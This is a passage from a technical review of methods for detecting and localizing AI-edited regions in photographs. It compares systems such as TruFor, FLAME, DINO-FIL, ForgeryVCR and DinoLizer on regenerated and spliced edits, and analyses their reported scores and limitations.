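The last step reduces both maps to one integrity score for the whole picture. The program computes the maximum, minimum, average and mean square of the anomaly map, giving more weight to trusted pixels, and the same four statistics for the confidence map. A small classifier turns these eight numbers into the score. Guillaro and colleagues recommend reading the score first and discarding the anomaly map if the score indicates an authentic picture, because the map then shows only random irregularities.

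The confidence map may also be less reliable on edits made with new tools, because the decoder learned to recognize mistakes from the same collections that trained CAT-Net's second version, and a new tool may cause different ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Image Manipulation Localization via Adversarial Evidence and Reinforcement Learning Judgment*, warn that networks can stay highly confident when the evidence is insufficient or the data have changed. Their localizer has one branch that detects signs of editing and another that detects signs of authenticity, and it re-examines areas where the two disagree. Chen and colleagues instead have a network propose a revised mask several times. A second network scores the old and new masks against the same forensic features, and the program adopts a change only where the new mask scores higher.

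Researchers still use ManTra-Net, CAT-Net and TruFor as baselines, although all three predate the editors of 2025 and 2026. They also use MMFusion, a later system that extends TruFor's approach by combining the outputs of several noise filters with the image. These baselines remain strong on the kinds of edits they were trained on. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, TruFor has an F1 of 0.82 on CASIA v1, a set of conventional forgeries, but 0.38 on AutoSplice, a set of edits made with OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

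### FLAME and the smoothness of generated pixels

Noise fingerprints show that something in a picture is foreign to it. In *Order within Chaos*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead look for a trace left by the diffusion process. Their localizer, FLAME, relies on the assumption that generated areas vary less from one pixel to the next than authentic ones do.

The argument starts with a simple model of a photograph, in which each pixel is the true scene *S* plus random sensor noise. The noise has variance σ² in each of the three colours and is independent from pixel to pixel. For neighbouring pixels *p* and *q*, the expected squared difference is then

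E‖I(p) − I(q)‖² = ‖S(p) − S(q)‖² + 6σ²

The variances of two independent errors add, so each of the three colours contributes 2σ². This "local energy" therefore cannot fall below 6σ², even on a blank wall.

Diffusion editing should reduce high-frequency energy in two ways. The autoencoder mixes neighbouring values, which averages out independent noise. The denoising network is trained to minimise squared error, which favours an average of the plausible answers, and that average is smoother than any real example. At the edge of the mask, the editor joins new and old content in the compressed grid, and the two don't quite match. The edited region should therefore have low energy inside and high energy along its border.

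Wang, Wu and colleagues present this as a theorem, but their proof depends on the assumption that diffusion output has less fine variation than authentic content. Experiments are needed to test whether current editors behave this way. The noise model is also idealised, because it treats noise as independent. The noise in a finished photograph is not independent, since cameras calculate missing colours from neighbouring pixels and smooth the result.

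FLAME measures the energy with a local adjacency discrepancy (LAD) map:

LAD(p) = average over the 8 neighbours q of tanh(‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / τ²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, which stops strong edges in the scene from dominating the map. The best setting was τ = 0.004 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (1/255 ≈ 0.0039). If two neighbouring pixels differ by one step in a single colour, tanh gives 0.74, and if they differ by one step in all three colours, it gives 0.99. The map therefore nearly counts how many of a pixel's eight neighbours differ from it at all. This makes it very sensitive to faint noise, but an evenly coloured authentic wall can look much like generated content.

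For this reason, FLAME passes the map to a small network, LAD-Net, which produces a verdict and a rough mask. The rough mask then prompts the Segment Anything Model (SAM), Meta's general model for outlining objects. FLAME leaves SAM's image encoder unchanged and adds a small adapter that combines the encoder's features with those from LAD-Net. SAM's decoder then draws the final mask. Without the LAD map, F1 on validation data fell from 0.66 to 0.38, and without SAM it fell to 0.46.

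The training data came from MagicBrush, a set of DALL-E 2 edits, and from 10,000 edited pictures in SID, a set made with latent diffusion models. Wang, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a second version on 500 pictures edited with Qwen-Image-Edit. They report these F1 scores on other test sets:

| Test set | TruFor | FLAME | FLAME, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CocoGlide (GLIDE edits) | 0.457 | 0.576 | 0.602 |
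| AutoSplice (DALL-E 2 edits) | 0.483 | 0.624 | 0.618 |
| Nano Banana edits | 0.092 | 0.295 | 0.454 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext edits | 0.276 | 0.391 | 0.548 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit edits | 0.312 | 0.408 | 0.603 |

FLAME scores highest on all five sets, but two of them are more familiar than they look. AutoSplice uses the same editor as MagicBrush, and the fine-tuned version had trained on 500 pictures edited with Qwen. More surprisingly, that fine-tuning also raised the scores for Nano Banana and FLUX.1 Kontext, which suggests that recent editors share some traces. The figures for unseen editors may be slightly optimistic because the researchers chose to stop training after three passes through the data, the point at which performance on those editors peaked before declining.

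The F1 varied widely with the type and size of the edit. On FLUX.1 Kontext pictures, it was 0.42 for replaced objects but only 0.23 for removed ones. A removal fills the gap with background that resembles its surroundings, so there is no object for SAM to outline. In a separate breakdown by size, edits covering less than 5% of the picture had an F1 of 0.46, against 0.79 for those covering more than 30%. A removed cashier or distant pedestrian may well be hard to locate for both reasons.

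### Pretrained vision models

Another approach is to start from a large vision model already trained on a huge collection of pictures. Lek and colleagues use SAM 2. Their program slightly blurs or otherwise disturbs the questioned picture, then runs both versions through SAM 2's encoder. Generated areas tend to respond differently to the disturbance, and small added networks learn to turn this difference into a mask. Only the added networks need training. They have fewer than a million weights, and training them takes two hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. The average F1 on four unfamiliar datasets was 0.42.

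*DINO-FIL* (Freitter, Fischinger and colleagues, 2026) builds on DINOv3, a Meta model trained on pictures without human labels. DINOv3 divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them through 32 layers. Earlier localizers built on DINO models, such as DinoLizer, generally read only the last layer. That layer holds the most information about what the picture shows, but earlier layers can keep more detail about texture and position. DINO-FIL reads layers 8, 16, 24 and 32, each of which describes every patch with 1,280 numbers.

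Small added networks reduce these to 1,024 numbers and bring in context from nearby patches. A decoder then combines the layers, starting with the deepest:

m₃₂ = φ₃₂(g₃₂)
m₂₄ = φ₂₄(g₂₄ + m₃₂)
m₁₆ = φ₁₆(g₁₆ + m₂₄)
m₈ = φ₈(g₈ + m₁₆)

Here *g* is the processed description from a layer and φ is a learned 3 × 3 filter. The final *m₈* has one value per patch, and the program enlarges it to a full mask. The loss is cross-entropy plus Dice. Training used 206,065 512 × 512 pixel images from the B-Free dataset.

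Because there is one value per patch, resolution matters a great deal. A picture resized to 512 × 512 pixels gives 32 × 32 patches, and one at 1,024 × 1,024 gives 64 × 64. Using the larger size at test time, without retraining, raised the best average F1 from 0.67 to 0.77. On Beyond the Brush, a set of automatically inpainted pictures, the best score rose from 0.44 to 0.68. Shrinking a picture evidently removes traces that the network can use.

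Training at the larger size didn't help, though. In an experiment with another dataset, SAGI-D, a network trained at 512 pixels and tested at 1,024 had an F1 of 0.78, while one trained and tested at 1,024 had an F1 of 0.74. Only about 21% of the SAGI-D pictures were at least 1,024 pixels on their longest side, so training at that size mostly meant enlarging smaller pictures.

DINO-FIL averages 0.77 across five test sets, against 0.61 for DinoLizer and 0.43 for TruFor. But one of those sets comes from B-Free, which also supplied DINO-FIL's training data. Without it, the averages are 0.74, 0.56 and 0.47. Freitter and colleagues took the rival scores from the DinoLizer study and didn't rerun those systems. TruFor scored clearly higher than DINO-FIL on TGIF, the predecessor of the dataset by Mareen and colleagues, with 0.80 against 0.63. TruFor's fingerprint, trained on authentic photographs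 that predate the current editors, can therefore still beat a much larger model on some AI edits.

Freitter and colleagues also tested DINO-FIL on 9,081 authentic photographs, a case which F1 does not cover. They counted a false alarm whenever even one pixel scored above 0.5, which happened in 2.8% of the photographs, or about 255. Across all the photographs, the network wrongly marked 0.32% of the pixels. Those pixels were all in the photographs with false alarms, so a false alarm covered about 11% of the picture on average, which is large enough to look like a real edit.

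### Language models that call tools or explain the mask

A multimodal large language model takes images and text as input and can answer in text. SIDA and FakeShield are two such models adapted to find edits. SIDA adds special tokens for the verdict and the mask to the model's vocabulary, so one system produces both, along with an explanation. In tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, SIDA had an F1 of 0.57 on SID, the dataset introduced with it, but 0.01 on Nano Banana edits.

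These models are much better at recognising objects than at detecting faint noise. *ForgeryVCR* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the model call forensic tools. The tools can produce an error level analysis, a Noiseprint++ map or a frequency spectrum, or zoom in on part of the picture. Each result goes back to the model as a new image. If the model classifies the picture as edited, it draws a box around the edited region, and SAM 2 turns the box into a mask.

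The base model is the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL. Its first training stage used 34,053 example investigations, built by testing which tools improved the answer on each picture in CASIA v2. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tried different investigations and received rewards for a correct verdict and an accurate box. It received a smaller reward for using a tool, but only when the answer was also good, which discouraged pointless tool calls.

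Across 25,588 test pictures, ForgeryVCR gave the right verdict on 82.4% and had an average IoU of 0.34. TruFor, retrained on the same data, reached 74.9% and 0.16. The comparison of verdicts puts the older networks at some disadvantage, because a single pixel above 0.5 counted as a verdict of "edited". ForgeryVCR's masks were far better on familiar kinds of forgery, with an IoU of 0.66 on CASIA v1 compared with 0.29 on the AI edits in SID.

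The same study tested whether reasoning in words helps. The researchers trained versions of the model with and without forensic images and written reasoning, and compared them on eight of the nine test sets:

| Steps before the answer | Correct verdicts | F1 of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 0.481 |
| Written reasoning only | 72.2% | 0.451 |
| Tool images and written reasoning | 77.1% | 0.581 |
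| Tool images only | 82.6% | 0.588 |

Written reasoning made the verdicts worse both with and without the tools. Another language model generated the training texts, so better texts might do less harm. The gain came from the forensic images, but only when the model chose them well. Calling every tool in an arbitrary order gave 75.5% correct verdicts and an F1 of 0.426, no better than using no tools.

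A separate language model checked the written reasoning for hallucinations, such as descriptions that didn't fit the picture or the tool's output. It flagged the reasoning for 9,881 of the 25,588 pictures (39%), although it can make mistakes too. On those pictures, the version with written reasoning was right 51% of the time, compared with 61% for the version without it.

In *ManipShield*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a system that gives its explanation last. They made 455,000 edited pictures with 25 editing models and had people annotate 100,000 of them. The annotators saw the original and edited pictures side by side, drew boxes around the visible changes and noted cues such as a wrong shape or texture. ChatGPT-4o then wrote explanations from the boxes and cues, and people revised them.

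ManipShield passes the output of one middle layer of a language model, InternVL3.5, to three small decoders, which predict whether the image was edited, which cues are suspicious, and a box around the edited region. The language model then takes these predictions and the image as input and writes an explanation. Accuracy was about 97% for edits from the model families in its training data and between 81% and 83% for four unfamiliar editors. The reported F1 of about 0.94 for those four editors is inconsistent with these accuracies, because 81% accuracy limits F1 to about 0.90. The average IoU of 0.75 is for boxes, so it isn't comparable with scores for masks.

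ManipShield predicts a verdict and a box before it generates its explanation, so the text describes those predictions and is not independent evidence for them. Five experts rated its explanations at 84.6, against 77.5 for ChatGPT-4o, but a good rating doesn't establish that the cues in the text led to the verdict. An explanation is most useful when it points to something readers can check in the picture for themselves, such as garbled lettering or a shadow with no object to cast it.

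## What changes when the editing model redraws the whole picture?

Full regeneration removes much of the difference between edited and original areas that most localizers rely on. Whole-image detectors, by contrast, often flag a regenerated picture but miss the same edit when the original surroundings remain.

### Localizers without a contrast

On TGIF2, their dataset of spliced and regenerated edits, Mareen and colleagues ran eight published localizers without retraining them. These are the average F1 scores of the best four:

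| Localizer | Spliced edits | Fully regenerated edits |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| ImageForensicsOSN | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The other four scored 0.13 or less on spliced edits and 0.07 or less on regenerated ones. The averages include edits of both objects and randomly placed rectangles, and the two columns don't cover exactly the same editing models, but a narrower comparison gives the same result. For objects edited with FLUX.1 [dev], where the spliced and regenerated files come from the same run of the model, CAT-Net fell from 0.87 to 0.04 and TruFor from 0.73 to 0.25.

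CAT-Net's performance probably falls further because it relies heavily on traces of double JPEG compression. Splicing leaves these traces intact outside the edited area, but regenerating the whole image overwrites them everywhere.

Even on spliced edits, CAT-Net's score may depend on how the test files were prepared. In *DinoLizer*, Doi, Itier and colleagues (2025) tested CAT-Net and TruFor on pictures from TGIF2's predecessor that they list as having original backgrounds. TruFor's F1 was 0.80, in line with the table, but CAT-Net's was only 0.23. They don't explain the low score, though converting or resaving the pictures before the test could have caused it, since either step overwrites the compression history.

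Regenerated pictures contain some information about where the edit is. Mareen and colleagues fine-tuned TruFor on equal numbers of regenerated edits from Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and FLUX.1, and its average F1 rose from 0.14 to about 0.75. MMFusion reached 0.74. The kinds of object in the test pictures didn't appear in the training pictures, so the networks had not just memorised which objects to mark.

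On object edits, the fine-tuned TruFor unexpectedly scored higher for FLUX.1 [schnell], the fast version, than for the much older Stable Diffusion 2 (0.87 versus 0.49). The researchers found that neither picture quality nor how faithfully each model preserved the surroundings explained the difference.

Detectors trained on edits from one family of models did poorly on edits from the others. A version of TruFor trained only on object edits from FLUX.1 had an IoU between 0.70 and 0.83 on new FLUX.1 edits of the same kind, but 0.14 on SDXL and 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 2. A version trained on Stable Diffusion 2 scored 0.38 on that model and between 0.15 and 0.29 on the rest. The average of about 0.75 therefore applies when the detector's training data includes edits from the tool that was used. Mareen and colleagues leave mask-free editors such as FLUX.2 and ChatGPT's image generator to future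 work.

### Detectors that respond to the surroundings

Whole-image detectors did much better on the regenerated pictures in TGIF2 than on spliced edits, where they fail so consistently that Mareen and colleagues didn't report the results. Of the 17 detectors they tested on regenerated pictures, 11 had an AUC above 0.8 for Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL or both. One of these, B-Free, reached 1.00 on object edits from both models. The detectors did worse on FLUX.1, where B-Free's AUC fell to between 0.85 and 0.88 and only four of the 11 stayed above 0.8 on every subset.

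A detector could give a regenerated picture a high score because of the new content or because of the redrawn surroundings. Nebioglu and colleagues designed an experiment called Inpainting Exchange to find out which. They assembled 30,000 triplets, each with an authentic photograph, a fully regenerated edit of it and a spliced version of the same edit. The photographs show faces, streets, interiors and other subjects. Three older diffusion models made the edits, which had a median size of about 4% of the picture. All the files received the same JPEG compression. Both edited versions contain the same new content, so a detector that responds to that content should flag both.

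The researchers tested 14 research detectors and two commercial services, Hive Moderation and Sightengine. The table gives some of the results. Among the research detectors, Corvi2023 is sensitive to frequency patterns, and DDA was trained on photographs that had passed through an autoencoder. Half the pictures in each comparison were authentic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy, regenerated edits | Accuracy, spliced edits | Share of spliced edits caught |
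|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 12.0% |

Each commercial figure comes from 1,000 images. Both services wrongly flagged about 1% or less of authentic photographs, so nearly all their errors were missed edits. A newsroom that checked only the flagged pictures would not notice the missed edits.

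The systems that did best on regenerated edits tended to lose the most on spliced ones (rank correlation 0.95 across all 16 systems). UnivFD, a detector built on a general vision model, lost almost nothing, but its accuracy was only 55% on both kinds.

These failures can happen even when the forger knows nothing about detectors. Photoshop's Generative Fill normally keeps the original surroundings of an edit. Corvi2023 was 58.1% accurate on its output, and B-Free was 82.9% accurate.

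Nebioglu and colleagues then varied the parts of the picture separately. The table shows how often Corvi2023 flagged each version as AI-generated:

| Picture | New content? | Surroundings from an autoencoder? | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic photograph | No | No | 1% |
| Authentic photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Regenerated edit with the original content put back | No | Yes | 88% |
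| Regenerated edit | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Spliced edit | Yes | No | 11% |
| Edit by RePaint, which works directly on pixels | Yes | No | 10% |

Removing all the new content from a regenerated edit changed Corvi2023's detection rate by one percentage point, while restoring the original surroundings changed it by 78. The join between old and new pixels can't explain this difference, because Corvi2023 still flagged the third picture, which has a join, and missed RePaint's edits, which have none.

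Other detectors depended on the surroundings to different degrees. DDA flagged 94% of the photographs that had only passed through the autoencoder, and SPAI, another research detector, flagged 61%. The researchers estimate that the surroundings influenced Corvi2023, DDA and the two commercial services at least 36 times as much as the new content did, but influenced B-Free and SPAI only about twice as much.

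Some detectors hardly respond to the autoencoder. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear layer on the output of several large vision models, which they left unchanged. The version built on DINOv3 was right about 94% of the time on pictures collected from social media and forums. It flagged 0.4% to 8% of authentic photographs whose only change was a pass through one of three autoencoders, while DDA flagged 68% to nearly 100%.

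Zhou and colleagues consider the low rates a weakness, whereas Nebioglu and colleagues consider the high rates an error. They disagree about whether a detector should report AI processing or only false content.

A detector that ignores the autoencoder can still miss many local edits. On BR-Gen, a collection of locally edited pictures, the DINOv3 version flagged only 45% to 61% of edits, depending on the editing model. A detector called Effort flagged 77% to 80%, but it also wrongly flagged about 61% of the authentic pictures in Chameleon, another test set, so it may have caught more edits only because it flags more pictures overall.

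### Why an autoencoder weakens sensor noise

Nebioglu and colleagues explain the trace in the surroundings with an argument about averages. They treat a photograph as x = s + n, where s is the scene and n is sensor noise. The encoder turns x into a small code z, from which the decoder reconstructs x as closely as possible. If training penalises the squared error, the best output for any code is the conditional mean, E[x | z], which is the average of all the photographs that share that code.

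For example, suppose a grey surface has a true value of 100, and noise turns each pixel into either 98 or 102 with equal probability. The code is large enough to record the grey but not the noise. If the decoder outputs 100, the squared error is always 4. If it outputs 102, the error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. Training therefore favours 100, and the noise disappears from the output.

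The law of total variance makes the same point more generally:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The first term on the right is the variation that remains in the decoder's output. The second is the variation among photographs that share a code, including any noise the code doesn't record. The law also applies to each spatial frequency separately. Sensor noise makes up much of the signal at high frequencies, so the loss should be greatest there.

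The argument depends on the code containing almost no noise and on squared error dominating the training. Neither is exactly true of modern autoencoders. Their training also rewards realistic texture, which could lead a decoder to add new grain. This would restore some high-frequency energy but not the camera's own pattern.

The researchers also found grid-like patterns in the spectra of regenerated pictures. Averaging would remove detail rather than add a grid, so it can explain the loss of sensor noise but not the grid, which a detector might also pick up. The measurements are stronger evidence than the averaging argument that the autoencoder is the source. Passing photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with no editing, reproduced 97.3% of the spectral change in the surroundings. Adding the diffusion steps while holding the code fixed contributed another 1.6%. A simple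 linear classifier given only the spectrum of the surroundings told regenerated pictures from authentic ones with an AUC of 0.941.

A larger code should lose less. FLUX.1's autoencoder stores 16 values in each cell of the grid, against four for Stable Diffusion, and it left a weaker trace:

| Editing model | Values per cell | Change in the surroundings | Accuracy of Corvi2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 2.41 | 95.1% |
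| SDXL | 4 | 2.18 | 91.7% |
| FLUX.1 Fill | 16 | 1.63 | 88.2% |
| RePaint | no autoencoder | 0.00 | 54.8% |

Four models are too few to establish a law, but they fall in the order the explanation predicts. This pattern also suggests that detectors that rely on this trace will get worse as autoencoders improve.

### What the accuracy bound proves

Nebioglu and colleagues also present a proof about detectors in general. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, D compares authentic pictures with edited ones, and it splits into two parts:

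D(picture) = D(surroundings) + D(edited region, given the surroundings)

Restoring the original surroundings reduces the first part to zero but can increase the second, because generated content now sits among camera pixels. The total falls only if the first part was larger than that increase. The researchers assume it was, and in their measurements this holds for edits covering up to about 80% of the picture, which includes 99% of their collection.

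With equal numbers of authentic and edited pictures, the accuracy of any possible detector obeys

accuracy ≤ ½ + √(D/8)

A smaller D therefore gives a lower ceiling, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the best achievable accuracy has fallen, since it may already have been far below the ceiling. When D is 2 or more, the ceiling is at least 100% and rules out nothing. If splicing reduced D from 50 to 10, for example, the ceiling would fall from 300% to 162%. The proof doesn't include a value of D for real pictures, so it can't be used to predict the results of about 55%, which come entirely from the experiment.

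Spliced edits can still be detectable under the bound, because the second part of D includes the mismatch between new content and its surroundings, which localizers use. CAT-Net reaches an F1 of 0.89 on spliced edits in TGIF2, so splicing doesn't remove all the evidence.

### Why small edits get low scores

Pandolfini and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on wholly authentic and wholly synthetic pictures detect local edits. They used three networks, 337,272 edited pictures and 30,620 authentic ones. All three networks did little better than chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and improved substantially when it covered more than 20%. The network based on DINOv3 matched its performance on wholly synthetic pictures once the edit covered about 65% of the picture, while the one based on the older DINOv2 did so only above 80%.

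Edit size complicates the other comparisons. The DINOv3 network had an AUC of 0.88 for edits made with LaMa but only 0.41 to 0.45 for those made with FLUX.1. LaMa's edits covered ten times as much of the picture on average, so the gap could be due to the tool, the edit size or both.

The same problem affects their finding that "masked inpainting" is easier to detect than "full regeneration", with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.60. The first category contains many very large edits and the second many small ones, which may explain the apparent contradiction with Mareen and colleagues. TGIF, the predecessor of TGIF2, offers a cleaner comparison. The DINOv3 network had an AUC of 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.92 for SDXL when tested only on TGIF's fully regenerated pictures. The AUC was 0.69 when the test also included TGIF's spliced edits.

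Zhou and colleagues attribute the weakness of their detectors on local edits to global pooling, the step that combines information from the whole picture into one description. Suppose a network gives each patch −1 if it looks authentic and +1 if it looks generated, then averages the patches. An edit covering 4% of the picture produces

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × (−1) = −0.92

This average is almost the same as the −1 for an untouched photograph, and it doesn't rise above zero until the edit covers half the picture. Real networks don't weigh every patch equally, but a large amount of authentic content still dilutes the signal from a small edit. Regenerating the whole picture avoids this problem because it leaves a faint trace in every patch, which averaging preserves.

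Nebioglu and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by giving detectors only the edited region of each spliced picture. A detector built on CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, was right 87% of the time, up from 56% with the whole picture. Corvi2023 improved from 55% to 75%. The commercial services improved less, to 60% and 65%, so dilution isn't their only problem. In practice, cropping a picture this way requires already knowing where the edit is.

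Their results for B-Free also show the effect of size. The table gives the share of edited pictures that it caught:

| Edit size, share of picture | Regenerated edits caught | Spliced edits caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Over 40% | 100% | 99% |

B-Free performed better than chance, although the researchers describe its 51% as chance level. It caught 51% of the edits while wrongly flagging only 2% to 3% of authentic photographs. A detector that flagged images at random at that rate would catch only 2% to 3% of the edits. B-Free can detect some small spliced edits, but it misses about half of those in the smallest group.

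### Using both kinds of method

The main results fit into a table with two kinds of edit and two kinds of method. The localizer scores come from Mareen and colleagues, and the commercial results come from Nebioglu and colleagues, who used different pictures and older editing models.

| | Localizer | Whole-image detector |
|---|---|---|
| **Spliced edit** | Often works: F1 of 0.89 for CAT-Net and 0.75 for TruFor | Usually misses it: about 55% accuracy for two commercial services |
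| **Fully regenerated edit** | Usually fails: F1 of 0.02 for CAT-Net and 0.14 for TruFor, or about 0.75 for TruFor after training on the same editing models | Often flags it, without a location: 91% to 93% accuracy for the same services |

An examiner who doesn't know how an image was edited has good reason to run both a detector and a method that marks edited regions. A low detector score with a clearly marked region would suggest a spliced edit. A high score with an empty mask is harder to interpret, because it could mean a regenerated local edit, a wholly synthetic picture or an authentic photograph that someone improved with an AI tool. If both methods find nothing, the picture could still contain a small edit that neither can detect.

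### Training for both kinds of edit

An obvious remedy is to train detectors on both kinds of edit. Nebioglu and colleagues tried this with EfficientNet, a general image classifier. When trained only on regenerated edits, it had an accuracy of 95.2% on regenerated edits and 56.7% on spliced ones. Training on an equal mixture changed these to 88.8% and 68.1%. When three quarters of the edited training pictures were spliced, accuracy on spliced edits rose only slightly further, to 69.4%. This last version reached 58.6% on spliced edits from FLUX.1, which wasn't in the training data.

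Fine-tuning B-Free on an equal mixture of spliced and regenerated edits raised its accuracy on spliced edits from 81.1% to 83.6% and lowered its accuracy on regenerated ones by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning on regenerated edits alone raised its accuracy on those edits to 99.1% but reduced its accuracy on spliced edits to 62.8%. Adding more regenerated pictures to a training set can therefore make a detector worse at finding the edits it already misses most.

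Nebioglu and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training data adds only 7.5 percentage points on spliced edits. They conclude that a different design is needed, such as training a network to judge each patch separately.

DinoLizer, the localizer by Doi and colleagues, takes this approach and also changes the labels. The usual training data for regenerated edits labels the surroundings as authentic because their content is unchanged. But the autoencoder has processed both the surroundings and the edited region, so its trace appears in pixels labeled authentic as well as those labeled edited. If a network learns to treat the trace as a sign of editing, it flags the whole picture, but if it learns to treat the trace as authentic, it loses a clue that could separate camera pixels from generated ones.

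Doi and colleagues therefore use three labels: real, autoencoded and inpainted. The network starts from DINOv2, already adapted to detect synthetic pictures. It divides the picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and gives each patch a probability for each label:

p = softmax(Wz + b)

Here z is the network's description of the patch, W and b are learned numbers, and the softmax function turns the three results into probabilities that add up to 1. Training gives rare labels up to 50 times as much weight, so that small edits still affect what the network learns. The program avoids shrinking large pictures by moving a window of 504 × 504 pixels across them and combining the overlapping predictions.

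With the same network and training method, using three labels instead of two raised the average F1 over nine test sets from 0.60 to 0.64. In a simpler version that left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only two added blocks, the same change raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.58. The researchers report only averages for this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from regenerated edits, for which they designed the third label.

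Their other results do separate the two kinds. Doi and colleagues built a dataset called FOSSIL with seven models, including newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen's image editor, and kept the original background in half of the pictures. SAGI is an independent collection that also contains both kinds. These are the F1 scores:

| Test set | TruFor | DinoLizer |
|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL, spliced | 0.71 | 0.72 |
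| FOSSIL, fully regenerated | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| SAGI, spliced | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| SAGI, fully regenerated | 0.20 | 0.40 |

DinoLizer lost much less accuracy than TruFor on regenerated edits, partly because it was trained on edits by Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX.1. TruFor is older than most of these tools and wasn't trained on their edits. Still, an F1 of 0.40 or 0.53 means many masks are too inaccurate to rely on without other evidence.

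### Editors that take only a prompt

All these experiments use a known mask, but editors that work from a written instruction alone don't provide one. Nebioglu and colleagues name closed commercial editors as the main gap in their work, because these editors redraw the entire picture without revealing a mask.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LocateEdit-Bench*, built a dataset of 231,000 pictures edited by instruction with four open editors: Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. Each instruction was to replace one object with another, add a new object or change an object's attributes, such as its colour. ChatGPT identified the target object from the instruction, and the segmentation model SAM 3 outlined it to produce the true mask.

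The researchers trained eight networks on edits from all four editors and tested them on 24,000 further edits. The table shows three of the networks. Dice is the same measure as F1, and each score is an average over the four editors.

| Network | Pixel accuracy | AUC over pixels | Dice | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, a general segmentation network | 96.0% | 0.975 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| PSCC-Net, a localizer | 91.0% | 0.951 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
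| ObjectFormer, a localizer | 94.2% | 0.955 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Accuracy and AUC differ little across the three models because the untouched background dominates both measures. ObjectFormer has higher accuracy than PSCC-Net but produces worse masks.

SegFormer ranked first, although it wasn't designed for forensics. Wu and colleagues credit its ability to combine detail at several scales and conclude that localizers need to understand the content of a picture. But every true mask in the dataset outlines an object, and every test picture contains an edit. A network could therefore also score well by outlining the object people are most likely to change, without finding any trace of editing. A test on authentic pictures of the same objects would help tell these explanations apart.

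The same caution applies to the researchers' analysis of Qwen's edits. They found that the edited objects were darker and less colourful than the background, but objects in authentic photographs may also differ from their backgrounds.

When Wu and colleagues trained a network on one editor and tested it on another, performance usually dropped. Edits by BAGEL, which combines image understanding and generation in one model, were the hardest for networks that hadn't trained on them. The dataset contains no object removals. An outline of the target object wouldn't work for removals, since the object is no longer in the edited picture.

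### Which region counts as edited?

When every pixel in a file is new, researchers have to decide which changes a localizer should find.

The size of a pixel's change is a poor guide to whether it was deliberately edited. Nebioglu and colleagues found that 43% of the total change in their regenerated pictures lay outside the mask, where the content was supposed to stay the same. A cut-off could exclude the smallest differences, but its value would be arbitrary. The autoencoder changes detailed areas such as foliage more than smooth ones, while a deliberate edit to a pale sign might alter the pixel values only slightly.

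Neither the user's mask nor an outline of the target object includes the edit's side effects. If an editing model recolours a traffic light and also garbles the street sign beside it, the sign is authentic according to both kinds of mask. A localizer that marked the sign would lose precision for finding a real change. A mask around the police badge added to the drug photograph in Maine would likewise have left out the altered text on the packaging.

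People can instead compare the edited picture with the original and mark every visible change, as the annotators for ManipShield did. This captures the edit's side effects, but it takes far more work, and annotators may disagree about which differences matter.

The most useful output for an examiner may be two separate results, one showing whether a model has redrawn the picture and the other showing where its content has probably changed. DinoLizer's three labels come close to this, since a patch can count as autoencoded without counting as inpainted. But its training labels everything outside the mask of a regenerated picture "autoencoded", even where the editing model changed the content unintentionally, so the network learns to treat a garbled sign there as unchanged content.

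## Do localizers work on edits and pictures unlike their training data?

An examiner rarely knows which tool made an edit, and the picture being examined may look nothing like the photographs a localizer was trained on. Many tests change the tool and the kind of picture together, so they can't show which change lowered the score. *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AUDITS dataset to separate the two effects. It holds 530,640 images, of which 71,131 are unedited. The photographs come from four news outlets and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The edits were made with eleven diffusion-based methods, of which nine replace an object, one removes an object and one inserts a new one.

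### New methods and new image sources

The researchers trained each network on some of the methods and kept the others for testing. These are the results for MMFusion, with AUC measured over pixels:

| Training photographs | Test photographs | Familiar methods | Unseen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 0.968 | 0.738 |
| Everyday | Everyday | 0.967 | 0.644 |
| Everyday | News | 0.886 | 0.565 |
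| News | Everyday | 0.923 | 0.570 |

MMFusion's score fell 23 points on news photographs edited with methods it hadn't seen in training. It fell 8 points when the model was trained on everyday photographs and tested on news photographs, and between 4 and 5 points in the other direction. (The paper's text gives the 8-point drop for the opposite direction, which doesn't match its own results.) When both the image source and the editing method were new, MMFusion did little better than guessing.

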